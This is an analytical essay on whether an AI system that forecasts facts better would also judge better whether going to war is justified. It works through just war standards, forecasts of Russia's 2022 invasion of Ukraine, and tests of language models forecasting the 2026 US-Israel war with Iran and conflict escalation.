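# Would an AI that analyses facts better also judge better whether a war is justified?

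## What has to be judged before a war counts as justified?

Jus ad bellum (Latin, roughly "the right to go to war") is the moral and legal standards for deciding whether to start or enter a war. A government that applies them has to answer factual questions, such as whether an attack is coming, whether the government can win and how many people will die. It also has to answer moral questions, such as which wrongs justify a war, which harms count against it and how heavily. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help intelligence agencies with the facts. If one came to know the facts better than any human expert, would it also judge better whether a war is justified?

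Suppose a government's neighbour has moved troops, fuel and field hospitals up to the border and calls it an exercise. The government's generals want to strike first, and the cabinet asks an AI system whether it should. The system puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent and estimates how much of the invading force a first strike would destroy and how many people would die on each side. Even if all these estimates are as good as the evidence allows, the cabinet still has to decide whether a 70 percent chance of attack is enough reason to start killing the neighbour's soldiers today.

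### Six standards, each with two parts

Realists think that morality does not apply to war at all, while pacifists think that no sound moral theory could permit anything so terrible. Just war theorists look for a position between the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the six standards they usually set for going to war.

A just cause is a wrong, such as an armed attack, serious enough to justify war in response. Legitimate authority means that whoever takes the country to war has the standing to do so. Right intention means that the government is fighting for the just cause and not using it as cover for another aim, such as taking a neighbour's territory. A war is a last resort if its just aims cannot be achieved in a less harmful way. It has a reasonable prospect of success if its chance of achieving those aims is adequate. It is proportionate if its relevant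 harms are not excessive compared with its relevant goods. Military lawyers also use "proportionality" for single attacks within a war, but here it refers to the war as a whole, including its aftermath. Judging whether a first strike that opens a war is proportionate therefore includes weighing the harms and goods of the war that follows.

Evidence and forecasting bear directly on one part of each standard. Another part remains when the facts are in.

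| Standard | Factual part | Moral part |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Has the neighbour attacked? If not, how likely is it to attack, and when? | Which wrongs are serious enough for war? Does an attack that has not yet come count among them? |
| Legitimate authority | Who took the decision, and who authorised it? | Whose authorisation matters, and how bad is it to fight without it? |
| Right intention | What do the leaders actually want from the war? | Do bad or mixed motives make a war wrong if its cause is good? |
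| Last resort | Which alternatives would work, how well and at what cost? | How much risk must a state accept in trying them? |
| Reasonable prospect of success | How likely is the war to achieve its aims? | How high must the chance be? May a people resist when it is close to nil? |
| Proportionality | What harms and goods would follow from fighting, and what from not fighting? | Which of them count, and for how much? |

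The last-resort condition shows the split between factual and moral questions most clearly. If diplomacy would do less harm than war and is at least as likely to avert the threat, war is not a last resort, and the facts more or less settle the matter. The case is harder when diplomacy would do less harm but is also less likely to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the question then as whether the reduction in expected harm is great enough to oblige a state to accept the lower chance of averting the threat. In an invented version of the cabinet's choice, a first strike has an 80 percent chance of preventing the invasion and an expected toll of 8,000 dead. Talks backed by defensive deployments have a 60 percent chance and an expected toll of 5,000, including those who would die if the talks failed. A better forecaster could correct any of these four figures, but it could hardly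 reach an answer without some view on whether saving 3,000 expected lives obliges a country to accept a risk of invasion 20 percentage points higher.

When the only alternative to fighting is giving in, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* treat last resort and proportionality as the same question: whether the expected benefit of fighting outweighs the expected harm of submission. Nobody knows a war's results in advance, so philosophers replace actual harms with expected harms, an average of the possible harms weighted by their probability. Accurate probabilities plainly help with this. But each harm also needs a moral weight for how much it counts, and philosophers disagree about those weights (see proportionality, below).

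The two columns are not fully separate. Estimating the chance of success requires first deciding what would count as success. Driving the invaders back to the border and replacing their government, for example, are different aims with very different odds, so an analyst who chooses between them without saying so has already made part of the moral decision.

### Is it a checklist?

How much a forecast can settle also depends on how the six standards combine. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the strict view that a state must meet all six. On that view, a single factual finding can rule a war out. If the AI shows that the country has almost no chance of winning, the war fails on prospects of success and the cabinet need not consider the other standards.

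The encyclopedia's current entry, *War*, rejects the checklist on the grounds that a war might fail several of the standards badly and still be permissible because it is the least awful option. A small people facing massacre, for example, might have a 5 percent chance of holding out and no prospect of mercy if they surrender. On this view, only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, and the other standards matter because they help determine whether those two are met. A just cause supplies weighty reasons to fight, while a lack of authorisation adds a wrong that the good done by the war must outweigh. A poor chance of success matters only because it usually makes a war disproportionate, since the killing is likely to be pointless.

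The current view seems stronger, since the strict one would forbid the small people to resist. On the current view, a finding that a war is probably unwinnable is one input to a comparison of harms and goods, whereas on the strict view it is enough to make the war unjustified.

### The law is narrower

The law on going to war partly overlaps with these moral standards. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". There are two exceptions. Article 51 preserves states' right to individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but they must report what they do to the Security Council at once, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Articles 39 and 42 allow the Council itself to take military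 action if it finds a threat to the peace and considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures would be inadequate.

So a war can be lawful but wrong, or unlawful but, on some moral views, permissible. Many just war theorists would allow a state to intervene against another government's gravest crimes against its own people, but the Charter contains no such exception for a state acting without the Council. Its text also does not require right intention or a reasonable prospect of success, although lawyers read conditions of necessity and proportionality into self-defence from customary law. For the cabinet with the neighbour's army at its border, the legal question depends on the word "occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether it allows a strike before the first shot, and better intelligence about the neighbour's plans would not settle that dispute.

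One argument for keeping the law on war strict depends on the quality of forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a state could, in principle, meet the last-resort condition long before an enemy attacks. But it defends the legal restrictions because people almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its unintended consequences, and it cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. A forecaster without those failings would weaken this argument but not remove it, because a government looking for a pretext could claim to have such a forecaster as easily as it can claim to have good intelligence.

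### How an AI comes into the decision

Most writing on military AI is about weapons and targeting, or how states fight. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led a research project on AI and the earlier decision of whether to fight at all, and convened its workshops with Steven Miller of Harvard. Their paper *Computer says, “war”* (2026) introduces a special issue of 13 further articles on the subject and describes two ways AI could enter that decision.

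In automated self-defence, a system acts on its own and its action amounts to going to war. Two autonomous submarines might misread each other and escalate, or a program might answer a cyber attack without waiting for a human order. A decision-support system gives people predictions or recommendations, and people still make the final decision. Parts of this already exist. Intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyse information, and US military contractors have reportedly tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements that opened their models to US defence or national security work. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that their proposal remains speculative.

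The two routes are less distinct than they look, because people tend to accept what a computer tells them, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who are formally in charge of a nuclear decision may end up merely endorsing an output they can neither understand nor audit. That is one of the four "complications" around which they organise the issue. The others are the loss of the human judgement and forbearance that adversaries rely on when they try to deter one another, the difficulty of justifying a war in public when nobody can explain the analysis behind it, and the changes AI brings to the organisations that use it. All four would matter even if the system's advice were excellent. The question here is how good its judgement would be, whichever route that judgement takes into the decision.

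Erskine and Miller argue that language models only predict which symbol is likely to come next, and warn that leaders may mistake the results for truth-seeking or even "ethically deliberated" judgements. This is a weak argument about forecasting, because people can check whether a forecast is accurate, whatever process produced it. The warning has more force for moral verdicts, because people rely much more on the reasons behind them.

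### Three claims that are easy to run together

An AI has analytic superiority if it is reliably better than human experts at establishing facts and estimating probabilities. The claim that such an AI would also judge better whether a war is justified might mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that the AI would predict more accurately than the cabinet's own analysts whether the neighbour is going to attack and how much damage a war would do, but even this is disputed. Renic, writing in the same special issue, observes that AI's probabilistic reasoning seems better suited to assessing prospects of success than to applying most other just war principles, but argues that optimism about this is largely misplaced because the limits of foresight in war are inescapable. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in the project's policy report, Erskine's *AI,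 Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, that states should hesitate to deploy systems that are not more accurate than people, because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Meeting that standard would show only that a system analyses facts better than people do.

A stronger claim is that the AI judges better once somebody has fixed the moral standards. The cabinet might, for example, allow a strike only if the chance of attack is above 90 percent, no peaceful option has more than a 25 percent chance of working, and the strike would kill fewer people, counted equally on both sides, than the invasion would. The verdict would then follow from the estimates, so better estimates should lead to fewer wrong verdicts over many cases. Real standards are seldom this exact. Phrases like "adequate chance" and "excessive harm" take a good deal of judgement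 to apply, and it is an open question whether skill at forecasting helps much with that.

The boldest claim is that the AI is better than the cabinet at choosing the standards themselves, such as whether 90 percent is the right threshold or whether an enemy conscript's life should count for as much as a citizen's. A pacifist and a general could accept every one of the AI's casualty estimates and still disagree about the war, so this claim needs separate support. Success at forecasting supports it only if the two abilities are correlated.

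### Keeping score

Of the three, the claim about forecasting is the easiest to check, and researchers mostly use two measures to do it.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an attack an 80 percent chance and it comes, the score is 0.04. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the attack comes. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, by the US Weather Bureau meteorologist Brier (1950), introduced the score with a formula that adds up the errors for both possible outcomes, which makes its figures twice as large.

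A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70 percent of the attacks given a 70 percent chance should take place. Calibration is not enough by itself. If it rains on three days out of ten (the proportion in Brier's worked example), a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

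Both measures need an outcome, and in the cabinet's case there may not be one. If the government strikes first, nobody will ever find out whether the neighbour would have attacked, so the 70 percent estimate can't be scored. The moral verdict is even harder to score. Historians may one day establish what the neighbour intended, but no later event will let them record the strike as justified (1) or unjustified (0).

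## Who foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and who foresaw how it would go?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, is a useful first test of how well anyone can supply the facts needed to judge a war. People had estimated beforehand how likely Russia was to invade and how likely Kyiv was to fall within weeks, so their estimates can be compared with what happened. Many of those who did well at forecasting the invasion did badly on whether Kyiv would fall.

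### Would Russia invade?

US intelligence agencies had excellent information and correctly concluded months ahead that Russia would invade. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, follows them from April 2021, when they noticed Russian forces massing near the border and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, thought a limited incursion possible. By mid-October President Biden's advisers could show him intercepted messages, reports from human sources and satellite images pointing to a huge attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would favour tanks. Some officials still thought that Vladimir Putin only wanted to intimidate Ukraine, but British intelligence shared the US agencies' view. The agencies were less accurate about the date, telling the White House on 10 February 2022 to expect the attack around the 16th or 17th, about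 a week too early.

Most allied governments did not believe the warnings. At the G20 summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. When Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in mid-November, those from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and argued that it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had at the border. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff.

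Jones, drawing partly on Shaun Walker's February 2026 reconstruction in the Guardian, gives several reasons for the disbelief. American intelligence had lost credibility over Iraq. The agencies also held back much of their raw evidence to protect their sources, so the allies had to take the conclusion largely on trust. Some officials feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to deter, and doubters could point out that even the Ukrainians had doubts. In the end the allies still disagreed about the analysis but agreed to start planning in case it was right. This was a sensible compromise, because a government can have good reason to prepare for an invasion it thinks unlikely.

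Ukrainian leaders disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly in November that Russia would attack in January or February, and that his estimate nearly matched the American one. President Volodymyr Zelensky was more sceptical and complained that the warnings lacked detail. On 12 January the director of the CIA, William Burns, gave him details, including a Russian plan to seize Hostomel airport outside the capital. But Zelensky also worried that talk of war would wreck the economy and that a full mobilisation would give Putin a pretext, so his public calm is weak evidence of what he believed.

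Oleksiy Arestovych, an adviser to Zelensky, later claimed that the leadership had known all along that Russia would invade and kept quiet to prevent panic. RomanS (2022) repeats this claim in *Predicting a global catastrophe*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, but it was a convenient claim to make after the invasion and fits poorly with Zelensky's arguments with American officials. RomanS also cites a poll from three days before the invasion in which only 35 percent of Ukrainians expected an invasion.

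The governments published no percentages that could be scored, but Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events, did. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the community's forecast that Russia would invade during 2022: 35 percent on 12 December, 52 percent on 18 January, 65 percent on 12 February and 89 percent on 22 February. The site also calculated a second forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. In mid-February, when more than 900 people had answered, the weighted forecast was 65 percent and the community median was 79 percent. The weighting, which should make forecasts more accurate, made this one less accurate.

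Bettors were slower to expect war. On Insight Prediction, a new market where people traded with real money, the price on the eve of the invasion implied a 78 percent chance. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the market's founder, Douglas Campbell, apologised for the figure. A single trader had bought nearly all the shares that would pay out if Russia did not invade, and there were too few other traders to push the price back. Campbell admitted that he could have moved it himself. On Manifold, another new site, the chance was only 36 percent on 14 February and barely reached 50 percent before the invasion.

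Most of the academic experts in one poll also expected Russia to use force, although the poll does not show how many expected a full-scale invasion. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, polled international relations scholars in the United States between 16 December and 31 January. They asked whether, within a year, Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of the 378 who answered, 56 percent said yes, 20 percent said no and 24 percent did not know. A scholar who expected only a small push beyond the separatist areas in the east would also have said yes. *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, makes this criticism and calls it striking that the pollsters did not ask about a full-scale invasion. The 56 percent is also a share of scholars,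 not a probability, so it cannot be given a Brier score as the Metaculus figures can.

### Would Kyiv fall?

The American officials who foresaw the invasion expected it to succeed. In the October briefing, Biden's advisers estimated that two forces from the north would take Kyiv in a few days, and that Russian military intelligence would eliminate Zelensky and install a friendly government. They expected the Russians to pause to regroup, then push west and leave only a rump state. Jones writes that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues were sure the Ukrainians would fight hard, but thought Kyiv would fall because of Russia's advantage in troops and weapons.

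Public forecasters also expected Kyiv to fall at first. On the first day of the war, the Metaculus forecast that Kyiv would fall by 1 April reached 90 percent. It dropped to 69 percent within a few days as people saw how strongly Ukraine was resisting. Manifold had a similar question at 54 percent. On Polymarket, another betting site, the chance that Zelensky would still be president on 22 April sank to 12 percent before recovering to 42. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* records the Kyiv forecast at 14 percent on 14 March and 2 percent a week later. Russian troops withdrew from the city's outskirts around the end of March, and Zelensky stayed in office.

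Some individual commentators also foresaw either the invasion or how it would go, but not both. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, put the chance of invasion at 65 percent on 2 February, when the Metaculus forecast was 49 percent, and raised it to 95 percent just before the war. But he also predicted no Ukrainian insurgency, and later admitted that he had expected much less fighting. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, but wrongly concluded from this that Putin would not try.

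Luttwak's reasoning is close to that of the French and German officials, and it helps explain why so few people predicted both the invasion and how it would go. If Putin would invade only when he could win easily, and judged his chances correctly, then a strong Russian army meant an invasion and a quick victory, while a weak one meant no invasion. To predict what happened, a forecaster had to expect Putin to seriously misjudge his own army or Ukraine's. Better information about the Russian army would not have been enough without some idea of what Putin believed about it.

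### Why did the experts overrate Russia's army?

In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a September 2024 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue that the expert community as a whole misjudged how the war would go. Analysts greatly overestimated Russia's military capabilities, dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively and presented a quick, decisive Russian victory as the likely outcome. Cohen and O'Brien find the certainty of these forecasts as remarkable as the error. They also argue that the error had consequences. For years, analysts had opposed sending Ukraine crucial weapons, arguing that a war would end too soon for them to matter, and after the invasion some of Ukraine's friends hesitated for similar reasons. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia’s Invasion and What They’re Still Missing* agrees and criticizes the media for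 still quoting many of the same analysts.

Some of the analysts had begun to answer in 2022, when Cohen and O'Brien first called for accountability. In War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022), a specialist on the Russian military conceded that Russia had performed far worse than most people expected, but warned against drawing sweeping conclusions about its military power from one bungled invasion. A commentary from another think tank, CNAS (2022), described a discussion in which analysts pointed to falsified reports inside the Russian forces and to an initial war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and put no single commander in charge. After the CSIS study came out, The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replied that wars are inherently hard to predict, from how they start to how they end.

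The point about the war plan is a fair defence, because an analyst could describe the Russian army accurately and still be wrong about the war if its leaders used it in a way that nothing in its exercises suggested. But this excuses overestimating Russia much better than it excuses being so confident. Few analysts gave Ukraine a real chance, though they had good reason to if combat performance is so hard to predict.

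There was also at least one clue before the war. Jones recounts that in February, American intelligence analysts were puzzled to find that Moscow had not given its war plans to the field commanders who would carry them out, and that troops arriving near the border did not realise they were probably about to fight. An army in that state seems likely to start a war badly. This looks obvious with hindsight, but analysts at the time could have read the same evidence as a sign that no invasion was coming.

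### What do the scores show?

The Brier score measures a forecast's error, so lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.25. Russia did invade, so the weighted forecast of 65 percent scores (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12. Kyiv did not fall, so the forecast of 90 percent scores 0.90², or 0.81.

| Question | Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia invade? | Metaculus community, 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
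| | Metaculus community, 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| | Metaculus weighted forecast, mid-February | 65% | 0.12 |
| | Metaculus community median, mid-February | 79% | 0.04 |
| | Insight Prediction, eve of the invasion | 78% | 0.05 |
| | Metaculus community, 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |
| Will Kyiv fall by 1 April? | Metaculus, high point on the first day | 90% | 0.81 |
| | Metaculus, a few days later | 69% | 0.48 |
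| | Metaculus, 14 March | 14% | 0.02 |

Both early forecasts about Kyiv scored worse than a coin toss. The best scores in each half came late, when much of the answer was already visible. A government deciding whether to send weapons that take months to arrive would have cared far more about the December forecast than the 22 February one.

But these scores can't show whether anyone was well calibrated. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90 percent chance, one in ten should not happen, and Kyiv may have been one of those. The same applies to forecasts of the invasion that look like failures. RomanS counts the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had given an invasion a 40 percent chance, among the pundits who failed to predict it. A commenter objected that a 40 percent forecast hasn't failed just because the event happens. Another asked whether someone who gives a one-in-six chance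 of rolling a six was wrong if a six comes up.

Testing calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated wars an 80 percent chance of breaking out. Even if her probabilities are exactly right, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer of the wars will happen and she will look overconfident. If a worse forecaster gives the same 80 percent to ten wars that each have only a 60 percent chance, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more will happen and he will look excellent.

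The Ukraine questions amount to fewer than three independent cases. Whether Kyiv would fall and whether Zelensky would stay in office both depended heavily on how well Ukraine resisted, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get both wrong. The successive Metaculus figures for the invasion all concern the same event, so they are not separate tests either.

A contest run by Astral Codex Ten avoids part of this problem. In early 2022, 508 people estimated the probability of 71 possible events that year, including a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The average of their answers did better than 84 percent of the individual entrants. Twelve of the entrants were "superforecasters", people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team had identified as unusually accurate, and the average of their answers did better than 97 percent. This is decent evidence that pooling forecasts helps. It is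 weaker evidence about forecasting wars, because most of the questions were about other things.

The winner's own account also shows how much one war can distort a ranking. Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, thought the other entrants were underrating the chance of an invasion, and he shifted his answers on inflation and asset prices in line with one. He took this gamble deliberately, since coming last would be no worse for him than coming second. He thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

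### Did an AI system see it coming?

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used generative AI to predict the full-scale invasion "with 80% certainty four months in advance" for a US government client, according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI is at once wary* (2024). The report presents this as fact but does not name the client or cite a document from the time.

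The firm's chief executive, Anshu Roy, had given his own version a year earlier in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). He said the company's platform, Guardian, identified strategically important places where activity was changing in late 2021. His team then looked at details as fine as local business transactions near Russian bases and, he said, saw people preparing for a long stay. The method is plausible, but Roy sells the product and gave this account after the invasion.

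The story has also spread into policy writing. *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), mentions reports that commercial AI systems successfully predicted events leading up to the invasion. SCSP (2025) announced that Rhombus was the top sponsor of its AI exhibition. The sponsorship does not make the claim false, but the report adds no evidence by repeating it.

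To check the claim, an outsider would need the original forecast, with its date, deadline and definition of an invasion. They would also need the firm's other forecasts from the period, including any false alarms. Neither news report provides these, so the claim remains unverified.

If true, this is impressive because an 80 percent forecast in late October 2021 would score 0.04, about the same as the Metaculus community's forecast in mid-February, and Roy says that the system uses only open sources. But it would not have warned the US government earlier than its own agencies did, since Biden was briefed in mid-October. Rhombus's reported success also concerns only the outbreak of the war, and neither news report credits the firm with foreseeing that Kyiv would hold.

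### Should Ukraine have fought on these odds?

Forecasts of whether war would break out matter mainly for judging just cause. The forecasters of 2022 did worst at predicting the war's course, and those predictions matter for judging whether Ukraine had a reasonable prospect of success.

If Zelensky's government had asked an AI system on the first day of the invasion whether resistance was justified, and the system had matched the best-known public forecast, it would have reported a 90 percent chance that Kyiv would fall within five weeks. The American estimate was even shorter, at a few days. If a war must meet all six standards to be justified, and success means holding the capital, these odds could have made resistance unjustified, even though Russia had plainly committed an armed attack. Ukraine would then have had to give in because of a forecast that looked badly wrong within a month.

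Someone could accept the forecast and still reject that conclusion. They could argue that losing Kyiv would not have meant losing the war, since the Ukrainians could have fought on from the west of the country. They could also argue that a 10 percent chance is enough when the alternative is a puppet government and the killing of the country's leaders. The second argument is strong on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current view, which rejects the checklist. On that view, the verdict might have stayed the same when the forecast fell from 90 to 69 percent, even though this tripled Ukraine's estimated chance of holding its capital, from 10 to 31 percent.

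Forecasts of defeat can also help cause defeat. If Cohen and O'Brien are right, pessimism about Ukraine's chances kept weapons from it before the invasion, which made those chances worse. A trusted AI system could have the same effect on a larger scale. If every potential donor relied on its forecast that Ukraine could not win and withheld weapons, the forecast might well come true, and Ukraine's resistance would then have failed the test of reasonable prospects partly because of the forecast.

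## How well do AI systems forecast wars?

Language models trained since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 have learned from a great deal of text about the invasion, so their scores for forecasting it prove very little about how well they forecast wars. On 2 February 2022, the Metaculus forecast for an invasion that year was 49 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better). If a current model were asked how likely the invasion was as of that date and answered 95 percent, it would score 0.0025.

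Researchers call this problem leakage, and it is hard to remove. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, cite an experiment in which models told to pretend they did not know an outcome did not behave as if they really didn't know it. A model that searches the web for old news can also come across pages written later. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, treats tests on already resolved questions as inconclusive, partly because many of the researchers admit to such leaks. In one of these tests, on 177 old questions, a system scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower scores are better). However, the system's probabilities were adjusted afterwards and the crowd's were not. Without the adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

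The choice of question can give away the answer too. Russian troops also massed near Ukraine in April 2021 but did not invade that spring, and few people would now test a model on that month. If testers pick only crises that ended in war, a model that always predicts war will get every question right. A fair test needs events from after the model's training ended, and preferably forecasts recorded before the outcome was known.

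### A test on the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after the models then available had finished training. Li and colleagues used the war to test five of them: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with answers they could check. For each moment, they gave the models only news articles published before it, from a dozen outlets, and asked for a probability. One of Qwen's answers described the articles as "simulated future news from 2026", which suggests that its training data did not cover the war.

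The score is 1 minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, so higher is better here. A model that gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.80, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.50. The five models averaged 0.72.

| Theme (average score) | Moment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial outbreak (0.74) | 27 February, eve of the war | 0.71 |
| | 28 February, US and Israeli strikes | 0.80 |
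| | 28 February, Iranian strikes | 0.71 |
| Threshold crossings (0.67) | 1 March, missiles towards British bases on Cyprus | 0.73 |
| | 2 March, damage to the Natanz nuclear facility | 0.68 |
| | 3 March, US evacuation of citizens | 0.73 |
| | 3 March, nine countries involved, Israeli ground invasion of Lebanon | 0.55 |
| Economic shockwaves (0.79) | 1 March, attacks on a refinery and a tanker | 0.73 |
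| | 2 March, Qatar halts energy production | 0.85 |
| Political signalling (0.67) | 3 March, new supreme leader | 0.76 |
| | 6 March, Iranian apology to neighbouring countries | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable at tracing economic effects than at interpreting what leaders intend. This is plausible, but some of the economic questions were also very easy, such as whether gas prices would rise significantly after Qatar had stopped producing. The average fell to 0.34 on an economic question that depended on whether governments would send navies to escort merchant ships. The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. They gave this an average probability of 82 percent, but it had not happened when the researchers checked.

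The scoring method also rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.58, while one who says 100 percent can expect 0.70. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the honest forecaster, who can expect 0.21 against the other's 0.30. GPT-5.4 came last of the five models under the study's method, with 0.63, but this may only mean that it was the most cautious. Li and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models.

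### Two answers on the eve of war

For a government that wants to know whether an attack is coming, the answers for 27 February matter most. Li and colleagues asked each model whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory and, separately, whether it could prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. Their detailed scores imply these probabilities:

| Model | US strikes on Iran | Diplomacy or sanctions over military action |
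|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75% | 65% |

The models' answers on strikes were good. But if choosing diplomacy over military action means not striking, each model's probabilities for strikes and for diplomacy should add up to no more than 100 percent. They add up to 126 percent for Claude and Kimi, 135 for GPT-5.4 and 140 for the other two. When asked about strikes, the models emphasised the size of the American build-up and how much credibility Washington would lose by backing down. When asked about diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave much more weight to reports of progress at the talks in Geneva.

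The way the questions were asked partly excuses the models' conflicting answers. The questions had no deadline, so the United States could have put diplomacy first for a month and attacked later. The second question also began with "could", which encourages a generous answer. And because the researchers asked each question separately, no model could compare its two answers. But a cabinet might easily make the same mistake of asking one question in isolation. If it had asked GPT-5.4 only about diplomacy, it would have concluded that war was probably not imminent.

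It is also unclear how much of the models' accuracy on strikes came from their own analysis. Qwen's answer to a later question mentions a press report from 18 February in which a source put the chance of military action at 90 percent, so a model could have done well by repeating what it read. No human forecasters answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models were more accurate than a careful newspaper reader would have been.

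The test is also limited because it covers only a week of one war and each model answered each question only once. The researchers waited as little as a week before counting an event as not having happened. Li and colleagues also chose the moments in hindsight, because something important had happened at each. The sample has no quiet weeks or crises that died down, so the test can't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

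Some later news also got through the date filter. One question for 28 February was whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, and Claude put the chance at 95 percent, the highest of the five models. But in its answer, Claude mentioned that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in five countries and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader. Li and colleagues date the succession to 3 March, and Mint's *Iran War Timeline* (2026) dates it to 8 March. Perhaps a news site had kept updating a page under its original date. All five models received the same articles, so the later news may have helped the others as well.

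### Did the models foresee how the war would end?

Li and colleagues also asked at every moment how the conflict would most likely be resolved and when. They did not score these answers because the war was still going on when they finished in mid-March, and nobody seems to have published scores since. But later events allow a rough check.

The fighting between the United States and Iran lasted about 40 days, until Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, which Mint dates to 7 April. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported a preliminary agreement on 15 June to end the war. President Trump signed it two days later, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

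Before the first strikes, all five models expected a fairly quick and clean resolution. GPT-5.4 thought the likeliest path was a narrow nuclear deal mediated by Oman. By 6 March, a week into the war, their forecasts were closer to what happened:

| Forecast on 6 March | Dates implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: first meaningful de-escalation in 2 to 4 weeks | 20 March to 3 April | Ceasefire on 7 April, a few days late |
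| Qwen and Kimi: de-escalation in 4 to 8 weeks | 3 April to 1 May | Ceasefire inside the range |
| Claude: formal framework in 6 to 12 weeks | 17 April to 29 May | Agreement in mid-June, over two weeks late |
| Gemini: hostilities cease in 3 to 6 months | June to early September | Agreement inside the range, ceasefire two months before it |

This is a respectable result, since a forecaster who expected either a quick Iranian collapse or a war lasting years would have done much worse. But the ranges are wide, and they can't be given a Brier score because the researchers condensed them from long answers without attaching probabilities. The war's end date is also debatable. Anadolu's *How the US-Israel war with Iran unfolded over 108 days* (2026) notes that Israel was left out of the ceasefire negotiations and kept fighting in Lebanon. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi also expected a frozen conflict in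 the long run. The June agreement left much of the nuclear dispute to further talks, so it did not settle whether they were right.

### Forecasting escalation in 22 countries

Testing whether a model can tell a dangerous month from an ordinary one requires data from more than one war. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested this in 22 countries, most with active conflicts. The task was to predict whether deaths in a 30-day period would exceed the recent level by more than 30 percent. Escalation occurred in 132 of the 660 test cases.

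Nemkova tested two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, giving them only the name of the country and the dates. She compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that calculates a probability from a set of measurements. The regression used eleven measurements from the preceding month, such as the number of deaths and whether it was rising, but not the name of the country.

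Her measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a forecaster's alarms that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of real escalations that the forecaster catches. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better, whereas a lower Brier score is better.

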